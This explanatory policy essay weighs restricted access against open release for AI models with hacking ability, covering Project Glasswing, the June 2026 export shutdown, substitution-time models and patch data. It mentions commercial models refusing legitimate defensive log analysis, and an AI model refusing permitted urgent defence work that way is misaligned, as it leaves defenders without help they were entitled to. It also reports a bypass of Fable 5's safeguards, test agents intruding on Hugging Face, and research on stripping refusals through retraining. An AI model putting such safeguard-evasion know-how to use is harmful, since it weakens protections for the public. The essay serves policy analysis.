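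Project Glasswing is the best-known defender-first window, a period when selected defenders have a capability before its developer releases it more widely. Anthropic began it on 7 April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. It later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body. The partners mostly search their own software for flaws, while Anthropic searches open-source projects and reports what it finds.

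On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use. It runs on the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5, with safeguards meant to block the model's hacking abilities. The selected defenders therefore had about two months before anyone else could lawfully use a model of this class.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February 2026, is open to a wider group. It verifies individual security workers as well as companies and lets them use its models with fewer refusals. Anthropic also widened access in October, when it merged Glasswing with its programme for verified professionals (Todd, 2026, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*). There are now three tiers of access. Anthropic acknowledges in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that the safeguards on its public models block most cyber work,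 so a security tester who needs help with an exploit has to apply for access.

A longer access list reaches more defenders but also creates more places where a leak can start. A few people who weren't on the list were reportedly using Mythos Preview the day Anthropic announced it, when the list was shortest.

### The June order and the export letter

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review in which developers can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before releasing it. Ten days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The requirement applied worldwide and included Anthropic's own non-citizen staff in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it shut off both models for everyone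 that evening.

Officials told Anthropic that they acted after learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Anthropic replied that the technique worked only in one narrow case and could produce similar help from other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If so, the shutdown did little to slow attackers, because they could still use GPT-5.5. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and outsiders who did not know the technique could not check its claims.

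Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused the Pentagon's contract terms. Kahn reports that some people saw the letter as further punishment. Others thought Anthropic had brought the letter on itself by describing Mythos as too dangerous to release.

On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence rule for Mythos 5. The exemption did not cover Fable 5 (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after what Lutnick described as two weeks of work with Anthropic (Fortune, 2026).

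For those two weeks, organisations that defend critical infrastructure could not use Mythos 5. Fable 5 was also less useful when it returned. The risk intelligence company RANE (2026) noted that some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, would go to the weaker Opus 4.8 instead. Most people who use a model to debug code are not attackers. No published evidence shows whether the shutdown prevented an attack.

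### Is remote use of a model an export?

When Anthropic's foreign customers sent prompts to its servers and got answers back, the Commerce Department treated this as a release of controlled technology, even though the customers never received the model's weights. Sending a foreigner a copy of the weights would look much like an ordinary export.

Mayer Brown, a law firm, sees two main difficulties with that position. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department itself had said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives neither technology nor source code. A bill now before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacks that power today. (The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, since its sponsors may only want to remove doubt.)

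It is also unclear whether a model counts as "technology". In export law, the word means information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not identify that item. An earlier rule, which the Trump administration had declined to enforce, covered models' weights but not the models themselves.

The government has a better argument about who might receive the models' help. Its letter was based partly on a rule against exports that could reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, and Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give this worry a factual basis. A model's answer might also contain controlled technology, such as instructions for building intrusion software. These arguments support limits on hacking help for particular countries, but they do much less to justify stopping a Canadian from using Fable 5 to summarise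 a contract.

The department often sends such private letters to block sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to named buyers. A ban on every foreign national was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter. The government has since lifted the controls, so the court may never rule on the letter, and the same dispute could arise over the next model.

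### Who finds a substitute first?

A restriction delays someone only until they find a good enough replacement. Commey (2026) models this mathematically in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. The central quantity is substitution time, or how long a given actor needs to obtain an adequate equivalent of the withheld capability by any route, including theft, distillation, a reseller or a rival's open-weight release.

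Commey assumes each group finds a substitute at a constant rate. At a rate of *r* a year, a group waits 1/*r* years on average, and the chance that it has a substitute after *t* years is 1 − e^(−*rt*). The table uses Commey's illustrative rates of 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 a year for excluded defenders. Its last row is based on the assumption that low-skilled attackers find no substitute.

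| Group | Average wait | Has a substitute within a year | Gain in access after a year if the model is open from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 1.05 years | 61% | 39 percentage points |
| Excluded defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 50 percentage points |
| Low-skilled attackers | No substitute | 0% | 100 percentage points |

With these numbers, restriction leaves sophisticated attackers ahead of the defenders it shuts out. This happens whenever attackers find substitutes for the restricted model faster than defenders do, and the result reverses when defenders are faster. In one of Commey's examples, with substitution rates of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, immediate release adds 3.7 times as much to the attackers' expected capability as to the defenders'.

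No one has measured how much restricting access to AI models slows attackers compared with defenders. A state agency can steal a model or run thousands of fake accounts, which a hospital cannot. But the hospital can lawfully buy a similar product from another developer or hire a security firm that already has access. The best state agencies can probably get a restricted model or a substitute faster than most hospitals can, but it is much less clear that an ordinary ransomware gang can do so faster than a security company.

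The best argument for restriction is that openness gives low-skilled attackers the most new access. How much harm they would do with it depends on their skill and on the tools other people build for them.

Commey also compared four policies: permanent control, a defender-first window followed by open release, immediate open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few safeguards. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, open weights with safeguards was the best policy in 44%, the defender-first window in 31%, permanent control in 18%, and open weights with few safeguards in 7%.

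These shares depend on which combinations Commey chose to include, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. With a wider range of assumptions, control's share rises to 32%. Commey also assumes that open policies bring larger everyday benefits, such as privacy and competition. As those assumed benefits grow from the bottom quarter of their range to the top quarter, control's share falls from 31.5% to 6.5%. Faster substitution by attackers lowers it less, from 25.3% to 12.9%. The result therefore depends at least as much on the assumed benefits of openness as on who gets delayed.

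### When does a head start help?

A defender-first window gives defenders a real head start only if they have protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the developer releases the model. In Commey's model, if defenders deploy protection at a rate of *m* a year, attackers substitute at a rate of *s* and the window lasts *w* years, the chance of success is:

*m*/(*m* + *s*) × (1 − e^(−(*m* + *s*)*w*))

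The first part is the chance that defenders would finish before attackers found a substitute if both had unlimited time. The second part accounts for the end of the window.

| Deployment rate, *m* | Substitution rate, *s* | Window, *w* | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 6 months | 52% |
| 2.5 (Commey's baseline) | 0.95 | 6 months | 60% |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1 year | 64% |
| 4 | 0.95 | 6 months | 74% |
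| 2 | 2.2 | 6 months | 42% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 year | 11% |

With the first row as the baseline, doubling the speed of deployment helps more than doubling the length of the window. A developer that wants to protect people might therefore do better to pay for patches than to delay the release another six months.

The row with *s* = 2.2 is for attackers who wait for an open-weight model, which has recently taken four to seven months, or about five and a half on average. The formula somewhat underestimates defenders' chances in this case, because it allows for a substitute arriving on the first day. If the substitute always arrived after exactly five and a half months, defenders with *m* = 2 would have a 60% chance of being ready, up from 42%.

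Commey also leaves out patches that don't work and leaks from the selected defenders, which makes the formula too optimistic. A leak can be treated as another way for attackers to get a substitute, so its rate adds to *s*. If 500 people have access and each has a 0.1% chance a year of leaking the model to a serious attacker, *s* rises by 0.5 and the 52% in the first row falls to 48%. A leak that reaches such an attacker on the first day would end the head start almost at once. Mythos Preview reportedly leaked that quickly, though apparently to hobbyists.

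### What did Glasswing fix?

Glasswing's partners seem to have made good use of their head start in software they own. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times what it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Firefox normally updates itself, so most users probably got those fixes quickly. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reports that the programme had helped uncover more than 100,000 flaws by October. There is no public count of how many of them the partners have fixed.

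Outsiders can follow only the open-source part of the work. The May figures for reports and patches below come from the Cloud Security Alliance, and the November figures come from a dashboard where Anthropic (2026) tracks its reports.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

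The security company VulnCheck counted far fewer fixes, 217, and called it "a staggering failure" (VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026)). Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, traced the difference to two parts of Anthropic's records. VulnCheck used the entries marked "fixed" in a public ledger, whereas the 629 include every reported flaw for which Anthropic knows of a released patch. The larger figure is probably closer to the truth, because VulnCheck itself has tracked 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, twice the number in the ledger, although a catalogue entry doesn't guarantee a patch.

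VulnCheck's complaint that Anthropic added only 15 fixes in two months has the same problem. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws in early September. By November it listed 208 more.

Many of the patched flaws may have been minor. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 flaws that VulnCheck tracks. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the flaws were not very dangerous, but it could also mean that the programme succeeded and the patches came out before attackers noticed the flaws.

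Even the larger number of fixes implies slow deployment. Suppose all 629 patches were for the 1,596 flaws that maintainers had heard about by 22 May. Then maintainers had patched 39% of them after at least five months, which puts the patching rate, *m*, at about 1.1 a year. With *s* = 0.95 and a six-month window, Commey's formula gives a 34% chance of success. The true rate could be higher, because Anthropic misses some patches and some of its reports were false alarms. But it could also be lower, because some of the patches must be for flaws reported later, and a released patch protects only the people who install it.

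The delay comes mostly from a shortage of people. By November, outside firms paid by Anthropic had confirmed 6,009 of its findings as real, but only 1,862 of those had been reported to maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates of flaws already reported. Anthropic says others are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. A private list of thousands of unpatched flaws is also a target for theft.

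The maintainers are short of time too. In May, some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic now offers free scans to projects that opt in, but its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of its first 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. In July, the White House announced a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to check AI-found flaws and pass them to the right defenders. It has not published figures on how quickly those flaws get fixed.

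Companies can patch their own code much faster than open-source projects can. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, more than three times the open-source total after seven months. Anthropic explains that these companies were fixing their own software, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. The two groups of flaws may differ in severity, but the comparison suggests that for many defenders, staff time matters more than access to the best model.

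In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and objects that Anthropic asks people to trust data it won't release. If he is right about the model, withholding it did little to stop attackers from finding flaws. There is stronger evidence of a jump in its ability to turn flaws into exploits, so withholding it could still have stopped attackers from doing that.

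Moonshot was due to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performs about as well as Mythos 5 on simulated networks, by 4 November. Publication would end defenders' head start on that kind of attack. At Anthropic's last count, on 2 November, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the open-source flaws reported to them. Anthropic (2026) had conceded in October that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

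### When safeguards block the defender

After OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the platform's staff used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried leading commercial models, which refused to help because the records contained real attack commands and malicious code. The staff completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model run on their own machines (Commey).

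The attacking agents had been running with reduced safeguards for a test, so for a time the attacker's model refused fewer requests than the defender's. Running GLM-5.2 locally also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive records from going to an outside company.

The case is good evidence that safeguards can obstruct urgent defensive work, but it is only one case and rests on Hugging Face's own account. Hugging Face did not name the models that refused. Commey notes that nobody has reported how often they refused or how long it would have taken to get permission. A company already in a trusted-access programme might have had no trouble.

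The case also doesn't imply that the strongest models should be open. GLM-5.2 was good enough to read attack logs even though it was at least four months behind the best closed models in hacking tests. Defenders may often be able to work with an older open model while developers restrict the newest ones. Hugging Face itself recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted open model ready as a fallback. Commey instead suggests an emergency mode in which a provider lifts its filters for identified responders and logs everything they do. Attackers would try to steal the responders' logins, so providers would need to test the system against theft first.

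### The case for and against open weights

Supporters of open weights usually judge a release by its marginal risk, the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with other models, search engines and published tools. This test is sensible for a single release, because if attackers can already download a model that writes exploits, one more of the same quality changes little.

But the test can let risk build up in small steps. Each developer compares its model with the best one already available and releases something slightly stronger, which then becomes the baseline for the next. Moonshot, for example, held Kimi K3.1 Pro's exploit skills to about the level of a rival open model, which was still far above the previous Kimi's. A limit on total capability would catch this drift, but someone would have to decide where to set it.

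Independence from providers is probably the most underrated argument for openness. The June shutdown cut off every Fable 5 user within hours, including foreign defenders. No government or company could have switched off a copy of GLM-5.2 in the same way. A local model also keeps working if the provider raises its prices or bans the user's country. These benefits go mainly to organisations with enough hardware. Commey reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerator chips for running Kimi K3, far more than a small hospital could buy.

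The main argument against openness is that a developer can't take back weights it has published, whereas if it waits, it can still publish them next year. This matters especially for hacking, because a better harness or further training can later make a published model more capable. But waiting can also do permanent harm, because criminals may find and exploit a flaw that excluded defenders would have found first with the open model.

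The effect of safeguards on low-skilled misuse is harder to estimate. Many people who would type a malicious prompt would never retrain a model to remove its refusals, so even removable safeguards deter some of them. In the baseline case, Commey assumes that such safeguards prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse. That figure may be too high, since one skilled person can remove a model's safeguards and post the modified model for everyone else.

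### Can developers make open release safer?

Testing before release matters more for open weights than for a hosted model, because the developer can't correct them afterwards. The tests also have to be harsher, because attackers can train the model further. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight model, it retrained a copy to be as dangerous as it could and tested that copy. This gives a better estimate of the risk than testing only the intended uses. The 30 days in the June order would probably be enough for standard hacking tests, but not for finding out what attackers might do with a year of further training. The order is also voluntary and American, while Chinese developers publish the strongest open weights.

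Developers can filter training data to try to stop a model from learning dangerous skills. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed material on biological weapons from the training data of several small models. The models still lacked this knowledge after 10,000 steps of retraining on such material, and they did about as well as before on unrelated tests. But they could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt.

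Hacking is harder to filter out of training data than biology. A developer can drop papers on virology without making a model worse at programming, but much of what a hacker needs to know is ordinary knowledge of how software works and fails. Moonshot's filtering of K3.1 Pro's training data lowered the model's exploit score by only about a tenth. More aggressive filtering might lower it further, but would probably also make the model less useful for finding and fixing bugs.

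Tamper-resistant safeguards are meant to train a model so that later attempts to remove its refusals fail. In 2024 Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues reported a method that withstood thousands of steps of retraining. Later that year Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that small changes to the attack, such as a different random seed, could defeat it. For now these safeguards may make misuse harder, but a developer should assume that a well-funded attacker can remove them.

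In a staged release, the developer offers a hosted version first and publishes the weights later, so it can watch for misuse and still decide not to publish them. OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 over about nine months, while Moonshot staged Kimi K3's over eleven days. Eleven days is too short to learn much about misuse. It is also less than the two weeks or so that maintainers need, on average, to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview.

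Commey recommends tying a defender-first window to milestones, such as tested patches and the number of important projects covered, instead of to a date. This fits the Glasswing record, in which defenders ran short of people while many flaws were still left to fix. Milestones also give the developer a reason to pay for patches, since faster fixes would mean an earlier release. But a competitor that hasn't promised to wait can publish the weights of a comparable model at any time. After that, holding back the first model mainly hurts the defenders who are still waiting for it.
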